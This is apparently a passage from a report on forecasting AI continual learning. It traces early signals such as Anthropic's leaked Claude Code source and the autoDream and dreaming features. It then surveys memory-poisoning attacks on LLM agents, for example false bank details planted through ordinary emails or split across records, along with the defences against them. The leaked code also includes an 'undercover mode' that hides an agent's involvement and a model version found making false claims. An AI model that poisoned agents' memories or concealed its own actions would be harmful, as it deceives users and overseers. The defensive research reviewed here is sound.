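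In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argues that learning will have to go back into the weights, because an agent cannot keep adding everything it learns from more and more users to its context, and because compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. His disagreement with Mowshowitz depends largely on whether a longer context can replace months of experience on the job, and Patel acknowledges that it might. The *Continual-ARC* results on new puzzles slightly support Patel's view, but the products on sale support Mowshowitz's.

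Dated forecasts of the same event vary widely. In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, gave it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to take over much of AI research first, after which advances that seemed years apart might arrive within the same year.

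If Kokotajlo is right, the path from paper to product would shorten, and future lead times would be shorter than the gaps in the table above. There is some evidence that AI is speeding up the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI also says that people remain central to the work. These figures don't show how much sooner a finished product would arrive, but a team that relies on a two-year gap should allow for a shorter one.

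A forecast is easiest to test when it names both a date and a route to continual learning. In the scenario AI 2027, the leading model's weights are updated daily by early 2027. In late November 2026 that looked unlikely from the public evidence, and observers should be able to tell within months whether it has happened, at least outside the laboratories.

A 2026 survey asked AI safety researchers about continual learning, but only ten responded, and one of them asked the organisers not to present their answers. Seven answered the question about widespread use within three years. Five of them gave it a probability below 50%, and three of those gave it less than 30%. The answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. With so few respondents, one more response could change the results substantially.

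The survey's wording also affected the forecasts. One respondent who gave a 40% chance of widespread use would have given 65% for working prototypes that were not widely deployed because of cost, reliability or security. A limited release of such a prototype could be the event a safety team needs to prepare for. Two comments also reflected a reading of the survey's definition that requires weight updates, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skills. A low probability from someone who read the definition that way is no reason to worry less about skill files.

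### Hiring, funding and acquisitions

A company usually needs people before it can build something, so recruitment could give a long warning. The warning dates from the day a job advertisement first appears, or the day a company announces a hire or purchase. Companies edit and delete advertisements, so an archived copy is worth keeping. An advertisement that mentions training on live user data, for example, may identify a route, but a general title like the "continual learning engineer" above does not. The company may also be replacing someone who left, or hiring for a project that it later cancels.

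News of funding can come too late to give any warning. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its platform collects data on how an open model performs in a customer's applications and uses the data to retrain the model, which clearly points to weight updates. Three former Stanford students with experience at companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind had founded Trajectory about a year earlier. By the time of the report, the platform was already open to the public and had customers including the legal AI company Harvey, so an observer who first noticed Trajectory through the report had no lead time.

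The founders' careers are weak evidence about their former employers. The founders may have left because a large laboratory was not interested in their idea, or because they expected it to become valuable everywhere. But Trajectory shows that the first widely used weight updates may come from small companies working with open models, and anyone monitoring only a few large developers would miss them.

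Acquisitions can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic bought the software company Stainless in May 2026, six months before the November research, and Qubit's account of that research mentions Stainless in connection with building a knowledge base while dreaming. But nobody outside Anthropic could reasonably have inferred a new use of memory from the purchase.

Toner and colleagues warn that employment patterns may also lag behind the automation of AI research. A company could sideline its staff before it changed whom it hired. Similarly, if agents do more of the engineering, a developer might build continual learning with its existing staff, without advertising any jobs.

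### Changes to data terms

A developer generally needs permission to train on customers' work, so a change to its terms of service or privacy policy can point to weight updates more directly than a job title does. Suppose the vendor of the design studio's assistant adds a clause that lets it train on invoices and corrections. The vendor needs permission to store Marlow's payment terms and retrieve them next month, but it doesn't need the training clause for that.

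Permission to train on customer data is weak evidence of continual learning, because developers already use that data to train ordinary new versions of a model. The same permission covers a yearly release and an update every five hours. Clauses about automatic updates between versions, a separate model for each customer, or what happens to information already trained into the weights when a customer withdraws consent would be better evidence. Even then, lawyers may have added them to keep options open for a product that nobody has decided to build.

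A company may announce a change to its data terms, apply it to new customers and apply it to existing ones on different days. The lead time starts with the first public announcement. The date on which training may begin is also worth recording, because it limits how soon the data could reach the weights.

The lead time could be much shorter than for research. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that a company with its training system already built could release soon after the permission took effect. A reasonable estimate is a few days to more than a year, though it isn't based on any measured cases.

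Some weight updates would not appear in a developer's public terms. A company may already have the permission it needs, or may negotiate it in private contracts with business customers. Customers can also do the training themselves. Google's Vertex AI lets them adapt Gemini models through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the main model frozen. If a customer repeated this training every week with data from its own staff, the added weights would keep changing without any new clause in Google's terms.

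### Who decides what outsiders can see

Apart from changes to public terms, most of these signs are visible only because a company chose to publish something. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of AI research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies may not collect the relevant figures, may regard them as commercially sensitive, or may release the ones that help attract investors. The same incentives apply to a developer deciding whether to reveal a new training method, though their workshop report does not cover continual learning separately.

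This makes it hard to tell what a lack of published research means. Google published its work on nested memory and sleep in detail, while a competitor with a similar system might have published nothing. Counting papers would make Google look closer to release, even if the two companies differed only in what they disclosed. A company may even publish more freely about methods it doesn't plan to sell soon.

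Toner and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report key indicators, with sensitive details going to the government and general information to the public. They also warn that strict rules could make companies more guarded in informal conversations with officials. OpenAI now publishes measures of how much AI contributes to the company's research and says laboratories should be required to do so. An equivalent report on continual learning would need to cover which routes a developer uses internally, and whether and how often data from live use changes any weights. Regulators would then have much less need to infer these practices from job advertisements.

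## Signals that come days to months before release: leaked code, documentation and previews

Signs in a developer's software and documentation usually show which kind of learning is coming, but they may leave only a few weeks to prepare. The best-documented case is dreaming, the Anthropic feature that tidies an agent's stored notes between sessions. The first dated report of a similar feature in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appeared on 24 March 2026. A week later, Claude Code's source code leaked and included that feature. Anthropic announced dreaming as a research preview on 6 May, 43 days after the report and 36 days after the leak.

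### What each sign reveals

Developers often ship the code for a feature before they switch it on. A setting called a feature flag controls whether the program runs that code. If the developer fixes the flag when building the program, nobody can use the feature until a new version comes out. If the program checks the flag on the developer's servers, the developer can turn the feature on for one user or for everyone without an update, so there may be no further notice after the code ships.

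Unreleased code is good evidence of the route a feature takes to continual learning, because the code has to specify what it reads and writes. A program that rewrites a folder of notes belongs to retrieval memory, whatever its maker calls it. The code is much weaker evidence that the feature will be released. In *Does Claude Code Need Sleep?*, the developer 灯里/iku describes finding the unreleased feature in Claude Code and warns that companies try many features and then quietly drop them.

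Documentation leaves less to guess than leaked code does. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer starts a dream by supplying a memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and gets back a new, reorganised store. Each request also needs a beta header, a line of text that opts in to an unfinished feature. These details establish how the agent learns, but such pages are usually for people who already have access, so they give little or no warning of the first outside release. They can still appear months before general release.

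A limited preview ends the lead time because it is the first outside release, but it still gives people without access some time to prepare. Customers join a waiting list for dreaming, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* warns that breaking changes, which force customers to alter their own software, may come with as little as one week's notice. A safety team can learn a lot by testing the preview, but may have only a week to redo part of that work when the preview changes.

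System cards, in which developers report how they tested a model, tend to come out with the model. OpenAI's card for the preview of GPT-5.6 gave some weeks' notice of general availability but no notice of the preview. Developers can choose to state in a card whether a model's weights change in use. But they can also release memory features without a new model. Anthropic announced dreaming, a memory feature, 20 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 days before Opus 4.8, so anyone who checked only on model launch days would have missed the announcement.

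### How autoDream became public

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code "auto memory", which lets the agent save its own notes as it works. *Claude Code Memory 2.0*, a post on a personal website, dates the feature's activation by default to 26 February. The agent had no good way of tidying these notes, so they accumulated duplicates and details of problems that programmers had already fixed. One user, 灯里/iku, turned the feature off because it kept saving things not worth remembering. An observer could reasonably have guessed that Anthropic would try to fix this.

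The first public trace of the fix was a setting called "Auto-dream" in Claude Code's memory menu. *Anthropic's 'Auto-dream' Feature for Claude Code Automatically Compacts and Indexes Project Memory* (gentic.news, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reported the setting on 24 March. Two days later, Sawers (2026) described the same setting in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* and noted that there was no working command to start it.

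灯里/iku found the setting locked in the "off" position and asked Claude Code to examine its own program. Claude Code found a server-side flag, code-named tengu_onyx_plover, with two default conditions: at least 24 hours between runs and at least five accumulated sessions. The post is undated but probably predates the leak, since it doesn't mention it.

Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code when it uploaded version 2.1.88 to npm, a public site where developers share software. *Claude's 512K-Line Leak* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the upload at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. *Inside Claude Code* gives the date as 30 March, probably because it was still 30 March in the United States. Companies usually scramble their code before publishing it this way, but this package also contained a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at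 a blockchain start-up, noticed the file and published more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made over 40,000 copies.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. A spokesperson told Nolan that human error in packaging the release had caused the leak and that it had exposed no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Observers therefore did not need to check whether the code was genuine, but they still had to judge whether Anthropic would ever release the feature.

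*Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a programmer's blog post, identifies the lines of code that set autoDream's two conditions. Once both are met, Claude starts a background agent that reviews and consolidates its own memory files. The numbers match the ones 灯里/iku published, so for this feature the leak may have mostly confirmed what was already public.

KAIROS, another unreleased system in the code, would keep Claude running as a persistent agent. *Inside Claude Code* treats autoDream as part of KAIROS, while *Claude Code Source Leak* treats them as separate. The second account is easier to check because it gives file names, and autoDream has its own folder and flag. Anyone who thought autoDream had to wait for KAIROS would have expected a later release than the one Anthropic announced five weeks after the leak.

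Anthropic's official announcement of dreaming, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), shows the date 19 May, but the feature was public by 6 May. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported it that evening from Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco. The conference programme, *Code with Claude San Francisco* (2026), includes a talk on memory and dreaming, and Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026), dated 12 May, describes the feature as already introduced. Anthropic may have updated the announcement page for its London event on 19 May. Counting to that date instead of 6 May would have added 13 days to the lead time.

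The start of the warning period depends on what evidence an observer accepted. Someone who distrusted an AI-generated article and waited for Sawers had 41 days of warning, while someone who waited for the leak had 36.

### How similar the two features are

AutoDream and dreaming do the same basic job. In both, Claude rereads stored notes, merges duplicates and replaces entries that contradict newer information, without changing the model's weights. An observer who read the leaked code correctly would have prepared for the right general kind of continual learning, in which the agent updates its notes.

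But AutoDream and Dreaming are features of different products. AutoDream is part of Claude Code and works on memory files stored on a programmer's own computer. Dreaming is part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for businesses on its own servers. AutoDream starts by itself after enough time and sessions, whereas a developer starts a dream through Anthropic's programming interface and can add instructions about what to focus on. Each dream takes a few minutes to a few hours.

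The two also handle mistakes differently. Sawers describes autoDream as rewriting the stored notes, so a user would need a backup to undo a bad run. Dreaming never modifies the original store, so a mistake is easier to undo if someone notices it. But Dreaming can also spread a mistake further, because it looks for patterns across many sessions and several agents. It could turn Marlow's note and two like it into a rule that every client has 45 days to pay.

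According to Claw Times, dreaming also produces structured "playbooks" for later sessions. Alex Albert, who leads research product management at Anthropic, described this as the model creating a skill that a user would otherwise have to write. Part of the output therefore resembles a skill file, even if Anthropic keeps it in a memory store. A team that had prepared only to check facts in an agent's notes would also need to check the procedures in these playbooks.

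It is less clear when autoDream first reached outside users. 灯里/iku could not turn it on. *Claude Code Memory 2.0* describes it as a setting that users of version 2.1.87 could enable by hand, and the video *Anthropic Just Dropped the Feature Nobody Knew They Needed* reports it running unexpectedly. A server-side flag could explain all three accounts, because Anthropic could have switched the feature on for only some users. If some users already had it in late March, the lead time for autoDream was close to zero. The 43 days are the lead time for dreaming only, and the early sign of it appeared in a different product.

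### From first release to wide release

Anthropic's *Release notes* give dates for most of the company's changes to memory and skills. The table shows how long each product took to move from its first outside release to a later stage.

| Product | First outside release | Later stage | Days between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Memory in the Claude app | 11 September 2025 (Team plans) | 2 March 2026 (all users) | 172 |
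| Agent Skills | October 2025 | 18 December 2025 (open standard) | 48–78 |
| Memory for Managed Agents | April 2026 (research preview) | 23 April 2026 (public beta) | At most 22 |
| Dreaming | 6 May 2026 (research preview) | No general release by 9 November 2026 | At least 187 |

These are all Anthropic's products, and another company might move faster or slower. Only dreaming has a dated sign from before its release. For the others, the earliest dated sign in the table is the first release, so the table doesn't show how much warning outsiders had.

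The date for memory in Managed Agents comes from AI Frontier Labs Release Notes Podcast's *Claude Platform on April 23, 2026* (2026). An unofficial site, claudekit (2026), lists the move to public beta among the changes of 6 May. The earlier date seems more likely because the podcast covers a specific day's release, but the later date could make the gap as long as 35 days.

The Claude app's memory shows how a release to one group can give another group advance warning. Team customers got it first, Enterprise customers got it a week later, and individuals on the Max plan got it 42 days after the first release. A consumer regulator who noticed the first release would have had almost six months before memory reached free users. The first release could also be dated a month earlier, to 11 August 2025, when Anthropic let some customers ask Claude to search their past conversations, which counts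 as retrieval memory under the definition used here.

The product also kept changing. On 10 July 2026, 130 days after the memory reached everyone, Anthropic replaced a daily summary of what Claude remembered with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. A check built to run on the summary once a day would have needed a new design, and its builders could not have foreseen that from the date of first release.

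The open standard for skill files came out 266 days before Anthropic began a beta of "smart reports" in September 2026. These reports analyse how a company's staff use Claude and suggest repeated patterns to package as shared skills, which is closer to continual learning than writing skills by hand. The standard may be the best early sign for users of other agents. Another developer can support the format without designing one, so it could add skills to its product with very little public preparation.

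Dreaming was still documented as a research preview on or after 9 November. The documentation, *Dreams*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the supported models, and Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* dates that model's launch to 9 November. Anthropic had described the feature as "available to all developers" in its May conference recap, although developers had to request access. Anyone who took the recap literally would have recorded a general release more than six months too early.

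Previews can also expand quickly, so releasing a product as a preview may offer little protection. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is an example, though it is not mainly a learning product. In early 2026, Anthropic extended the research preview from its Max plan to its cheaper Pro plan after four days and made Cowork generally available after 87 days.

A team that had waited for Anthropic's November research on dreaming would have started 184 days after customers could first ask for access.

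### Use inside the company

A company can use a feature internally long before outsiders find any trace of it. Outsiders usually have to infer internal use from fragmentary evidence, and they can easily infer more than it supports.

Beta headers are one such signal. Anthropic puts a date in each header, and that date often falls before the public announcement. The table lists both dates for five features. Only dreaming is a learning feature, but the others help show what the header dates might mean.

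| Feature | Date in the header | Date announced | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Tag API | 21 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | −1 |
| Organisation webhooks | 7 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 13 |
| Dreaming | 21 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 15 |
| Usage and Cost Analytics API | 24 August 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 66 |
| Message threads | 12 August 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 82 |

Anthropic most likely settles a version of the interface, labels it with a date and announces it later. If so, its engineers were already working with dreaming's interface by 21 April, at least two weeks before outsiders learned of it. But the header for the Claude Tag API is dated one day after its announcement, so the label can't always record something that has already happened. None of these dates proves that staff were using the feature for real work.

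Other dates in documentation are even less reliable. The sample output in *Dreams* shows a dream created on 29 April 2026, a week before the announcement, but it lists the model as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic did not launch until 22 September. Somebody must have edited or invented part of the example, so it is not evidence that anyone ran a dream in April.

Anthropic's announcement contains better evidence of early use outside the company. Anthropic reported that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in Harvey's own tests. Harvey must have had access before Anthropic published that figure. If the figure was already in the announcement on 6 May, outside use began before that date, and the lead time was shorter than 43 days.

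Claims about KAIROS go well beyond the evidence. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a blog post with nearly the same title as the one above, says that Anthropic had "shipped it internally" but offers no support for this. Techzine says that the feature "does not yet exist". The code shows that engineers had built at least part of it, but can't show whether it worked or whether their colleagues used it every day.

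The leak contains stronger evidence that Anthropic was testing unreleased models. *Inside Claude Code* reports that, according to the files, the eighth version of a model called Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Somebody must have run the model to measure that. The files also describe an "undercover mode", in which the agent can contribute to public software projects without revealing its involvement. *Inside Claude Code* speculates that this might help Anthropic test unannounced models discreetly. Whatever its purpose, the mode would make internal use harder to detect from outside.

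### How far to rely on late signs

In the earlier worked example, observers took 20 days to confirm a sign. With the same delay, a team that acted on the first report of auto-dream would have had 23 days to build its safeguard before the preview, and a team that acted on the leak would have had 16. That might be enough to change a setting or finish work that was nearly done. The defence in the worked example, which takes 150 days to build, would have been at least 127 days late.

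Confirming these signals faster would help, but somebody also has to look in the right place often enough to find them. Claude Code went from version 2.1.59 on 26 February to version 2.1.88 on 31 March, which is nearly one version number a day. Nobody is likely to read every release by hand at that rate. A program could compare each new version with the last and report any new settings or flags that mention memory, skills or training, so that people would only have to judge the results.

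They would also have to log every flag, including those that never led to a release. Besides autoDream, the leaked code included a voice interface, a subagent called Ultraplan and a character called Buddy that comments on the user's work.

KAIROS shows how hard the scoring can be. On 23 June 2026, 84 days after the leak, Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, which Quartz (2026) describes as an agent that monitors Slack channels and builds a persistent memory of them. On 21 October, 204 days after the leak, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent". It is unclear whether either product descends from KAIROS, so a log of signs should also state in advance what would count as a release.

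Leaks are a poor basis for planning. Claude Code's source code had been exposed by accident once before, about 13 months earlier in February 2025, and Anthropic has said it is taking steps to prevent another leak. The line in the memory menu was visible without a leak, but only because Claude Code runs on users' own computers, which gives them a copy to examine. Managed Agents runs on Anthropic's servers, so if Anthropic had developed dreaming only there, outsiders might have seen nothing before 6 May.

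This is a bigger problem for weight updates, because the training happens on servers too. The leak exposed the software around the model, not the model's weights. Software on a user's computer might reveal that it collects corrections or asks permission to train on them, but it doesn't have to contain the training code. A developer could start updating the weights every night without changing the program its customers use.

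## Retrieval memory: poisoning defences and the time they take

Basic defences against memory poisoning would probably take one to three months to build. The first sign of dreaming gave less time than that, because it appeared 43 days before the preview and observers would have spent part of that time confirming it. A defence that still works once attackers know about it would take far longer, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a general one.

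### How a false record does its damage

The sender of the design studio's false bank details didn't need access to the assistant's memory, because the assistant itself saved the account number and used it weeks later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on a single exchange cannot cover both the saving and the later use in an attack like this.

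*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent can come to store a false claim. An email may contain a request to remember the claim, and the agent complies. The developer may have given the agent standing instructions to save anything useful, and the agent judges the claim useful. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may have the model summarise it, and the claim ends up in the summary. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which is a problem for skill files.

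The agent may later merge several records into a summary or a general rule. Merging can remove the source of a claim and give the claim more weight, because a general lesson may rank above a single note when the agent searches its memory. Lin and colleagues also cite tests in which an agent sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

When a new request comes in, the software picks the stored records that seem most relevant, usually by similarity of meaning, and adds them to the context window. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested their attack on 12 combinations of memory system and agent software. The attacker's claim was stored in memory in 76% of cases, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 73% of all cases. So once the claim was in memory, the attack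 nearly always worked, even though the same memory held the correct answers.

### From direct access to ordinary email

Early attacks needed more access than most attackers have. In AgentPoison, published in 2024, the attacker could write to the memory store directly. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. In MINJA, from March 2025, the attacker asked the agent ordinary questions and the agent wrote the harmful record itself, but the attacker and the victim had to share a memory. A studio would not normally give a stranger either kind of access, so these two attacks are now mainly of historical interest.

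In 2026 researchers turned to studying attackers who can only send an email or publish a web page. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built one such attack, GhostWriter, and tested it on five memory agents, each running on four models. They gave every agent a simulated week of office work to remember, then sent it malicious emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios. The agents stored the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. Even the most resistant combination of agent and model acted on it in 28% of cases.

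The most effective messages did not look like attacks. Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection (hidden commands in text that an agent reads). It caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as information or polite requests. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of either kind. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap. The best of their four detectors caught 84% of attacks with obvious wording and 43% of the rest, and adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. A developer who already screens for prompt injection still needs separate defences for memory.

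Released products have the same weakness. Dash and colleagues briefly mention incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, both reported in 2025, and Microsoft Azure, reported in 2026, but say nothing about losses. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot. The report is evidence that criminals will exploit an assistant that is easy to trick, but not that they used the chatbot's memory to do it.

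### Deciding what to store

A source label records where a memory came from, and a trust level sets how much the agent should rely on it. Labels don't stop an attack by themselves, but most of the other checks depend on them. An admission check, for example, uses them to determine whether a record may enter the store.

Torres and colleagues built three versions of such a check as part of a defence called AM-Sentry. In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed record from 0 to 1 on its origin, its reliability, its usefulness and the type of content. The software then calculates a risk:

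risk = type × (1 − origin)

An instruction has a type score of 1 and a fact has 0. A statement from the user has an origin score of 1, and an email from an untrusted sender has 0.2. The software rejects any record with a risk of 0.6 or more. If the model treats the bank email as an instruction to use a new account, the risk is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects the record. But if the model treats the account number as a fact, the risk is 0 whoever sent the email. The software could still reject the record as useless, but a bank account number looks useful.

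The strictest version uses a longer checklist, which includes whether a record could redirect communications and whether it contradicts the agent's existing knowledge. It rejects outright any record that scores badly for potential harm. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. This version let in about 15% of the malicious records on three of the four models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the longer checklist poorly. An existing method that judged only whether a memory would be useful let in 84%.

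The choice of model may matter even more in a real agent. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, through its normal chat interface. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded 88% of the time in a separate test, where other software decided what to store and the same Claude model only answered from the stored memories. The two tests differed in other ways, but they suggest that a cautious model gives more protection when it chooses what to store than when it only reads memories it didn't choose.

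Developers can also give the agent less freedom to write to memory. Dash and colleagues compared Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, using the same model in both. Hermes stores information much more readily and saved the attacker's content in 67% of tests, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. For false facts that looked like ordinary knowledge, the figures were 65% and 8%. Hermes also loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. Once a false record was in memory, it affected later behaviour 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Hermes's memory features are meant to help an agent with long projects, and the study doesn't measure how much less useful OpenClaw is without them.

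Cruder filters more clearly reduce accuracy on normal questions. Wang and colleagues tried rejecting any text that a language model found statistically surprising. At the strictest setting, their attack still succeeded 40% of the time, and accuracy on normal questions was 0.71, compared with 0.86 at the loosest setting. Rewording every record and question before use hindered the attack even less, and it succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

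### Consolidated and shared memories

A source label is useful only if it survives consolidation. Louck, whose 2026 design TMA-NM appears in the survey by Lin and colleagues, notes that an untrusted claim can come to look trustworthy when the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted records appear to confirm it. TMA-NM ties a record's authority to its verified origin unless somebody explicitly endorses the record. A summary of the bank email would then have no more authority than the email. Louck checked this rule mathematically within a limited model, but it works only if the software labels the original sources correctly.

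Keeping users' memories apart limits the damage from a successful attack. Lin and colleagues describe tests with artificial users in which an agent disclosed one person's records to another because it searched a single shared pool. Splitting the store, filtering records by owner, or checking ownership after the search could prevent this. But separation doesn't help the studio, whose assistant received the false email and stored it in the studio's own memory.

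Many teams also want an agent that shares what it learns. In Claude Tag, members of a Slack channel share one agent and its accumulated context. Wang and colleagues warn that in such a system, a message from one compromised account could influence everyone else's answers. A company can avoid this by making the shared store read-only for agents, which Anthropic's memory stores already allow, but then a person or a trusted program has to keep it up to date. If agents may promote private notes to the shared store, each promotion needs a new check, because a note about one client's payment terms that is harmless in the studio's own memory may be wrong for the partner firms.

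### Checking a memory before using it

AM-Sentry checks records again when the agent retrieves them. A language model drops a record if it is irrelevant to the request, contains instructions, contradicts trusted information, or comes from an untrusted source and contains claims that nobody can verify. If the studio's memory already held the bank's real account number, this check would have a good chance of catching the false one.

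With the strictest admission check and the retrieval screen together, GhostWriter succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on Llama. These defences made the agents only slightly less useful. For the agent that Torres and colleagues report in most detail, the score for how closely its answers matched reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it chose the right tool about as often as before. These results come from the simulated office week, where the researchers knew the right answers. A real office has more requests that are unusual but genuine.

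A false claim is harder for a retrieval check to catch when it contradicts nothing in memory. For example, the studio might have no earlier record of a new supplier's bank details. The check could treat everything from outside as untrusted, but clients also email real changes of address. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi, which found that penalising untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

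A-MemGuard, a defence from October 2025, checks whether related memories lead to the same conclusion and treats disagreement as a warning. It was designed for agents that remember how they solved earlier tasks. Torres and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for stores of facts, which contain no chains of reasoning to compare.

### Limiting what a memory can authorise

The best time to stop a false account number may be when the agent is about to make the payment. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that a prominent memory can override the user's explicit instructions and determine which tools an agent uses. One response is to let the agent use memories as information, but not as authorisation for a serious action.

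PerMIT, a design in the survey, requires the user to confirm an exact value for a particular tool. The office manager would approve one account number for invoices, and that approval would not cover any other number or tool. A computer-checked proof covers the agent's actions for a single user. Other designs track untrusted information as it moves through the agent and limit its influence on the choice of tools. MemLineage signs each record, keeps a history of how the agent derived it, and checks that history before sensitive actions. Its guarantee fails if the software misses an important link in the history.

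These limits can work even if the agent believes the false record, so they may be more reliable than attempts to recognise poison. But they protect only the actions that somebody thought to restrict. An agent could still recommend a dishonest supplier, for example, because a recommendation needs no approval. A manager who gets 30 requests for confirmation a day may also stop reading them.

### Expiry, deletion and rollback

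Expiry removes old records or gives them less weight. Zang and colleagues tested this after 100 further sessions. The attack still succeeded 57% to 66% of the time when the newer memories were about other subjects, and 49% to 59% when they were about the same subject. So newer records would weaken the false account number's influence mainly if they were also about the bank. A short expiry period would also delete Marlow's payment terms, which may stay the same for years.

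Deleting the false record is not enough if summaries or copies of it remain. LinEra, another system in the survey, records every source that was visible when the agent wrote a summary. Deleting a source then makes all the recorded summaries based on it unreadable. How much memory is lost depends on how much the agent summarises at once. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, and a standard score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the agent had summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A developer who wants to delete records without losing many other memories therefore has to plan for it before the agent starts summarising.

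Rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier state. This avoids the search for copies but discards everything the agent has learned since, and it doesn't recover money the studio's clients have already paid. It can also restore information that somebody had a right to have erased. Lin and colleagues therefore define a proper rollback as one that applies all current deletions and access limits to the old version. The saved version also has to predate the attack, and such a version may be hard to find if a false record stays inactive for months.

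### Poison that looks harmless when it arrives

An attacker can split a false claim across several records that each look harmless. One email might say that the studio's bank offers a second type of account, another that clients prefer it for large invoices, and a third might give the account number. The attacker can also plant a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end of the financial year. An admission check that examines each record separately may accept them all.

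*MemPoison* by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models with 1,227 cases and three types of memory. (Wang and colleagues wrote a different paper with the same name.) The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded and the agents' accuracy on normal tasks.

| Defence | One record | Several records | Dormant | All attacks | Normal accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
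| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 94.4 |
| Source reliability, at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| Consistency check, at writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 93.7 |
| Language-model judge, at writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 93.8 |
| Combined defence | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 93.8 |

The consistency check, which compares a new record with what the agent already knows, prevented 89% of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It prevented only 56% of those spread over several records and 64% of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that defences applied when the agent stores a record inherently miss some attacks, because the harm does not yet exist at that point.

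For attacks spread over several records, they support this by removing records and measuring how the agent's answer changes. Let *a* be the change when they remove record A, *b* the change when they remove record B, and *c* the change when they remove both. The interaction between the two records is:

a + b − c

If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it. Then *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, and the interaction is 1. If each record does half the harm independently, *a* and *b* are 0.5, *c* is 1, and the interaction is 0. The interaction averaged 0.18 in the experiment, so the records had some joint effect beyond their separate effects.

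Spreading poison across records also helps the defender, because the attack fails if any necessary piece is missing. Weighting records by the reliability of their source barely affected the other attacks, but it cut the success rate of spread-out poison from 52% to 17%. In the trials with defences applied when records were written, 39% of the spread-out attacks got into memory but failed because the agent never retrieved all the pieces together.

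The evidence of a blind spot is weaker for dormant poison. The language-model judge prevented similar shares of the dormant and single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (75% and 73%). This is likely because some dormant records are plainly suspicious. The paper gives the example of a standing order to copy a monthly financial report to an outside address, which a careful reader could object to long before the end of the month. A dormant record that only stated a false fact might be harder to catch.

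The combined defence, which acts both when memories are written and when they are retrieved, lowered normal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Developers seem to have little reason to rely on an admission check alone.

### Attackers who adapt

The defences worked much better in some studies than in others. AM-Sentry and the combined defence cut attack success to roughly 10% to 20%. Zang and colleagues tested their attack against eight defences, including A-MemGuard, source labels and a detector built on GPT-5.4. It still succeeded 41% to 66% of the time, compared with 67% to 73% without any defence. The best of the eight, which resolved conflicts between memories, left a success rate of 41% to 48%.

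Zang and colleagues tested each defence separately, which explains part of the difference. They also used a stronger attack, which succeeded 73% of the time in their undefended tests, compared with 32% for GhostWriter. Torres and colleagues developed and tested AM-Sentry against GhostWriter, so its figure of under 12% could be much higher against the newer attack, though nobody appears to have tested this.

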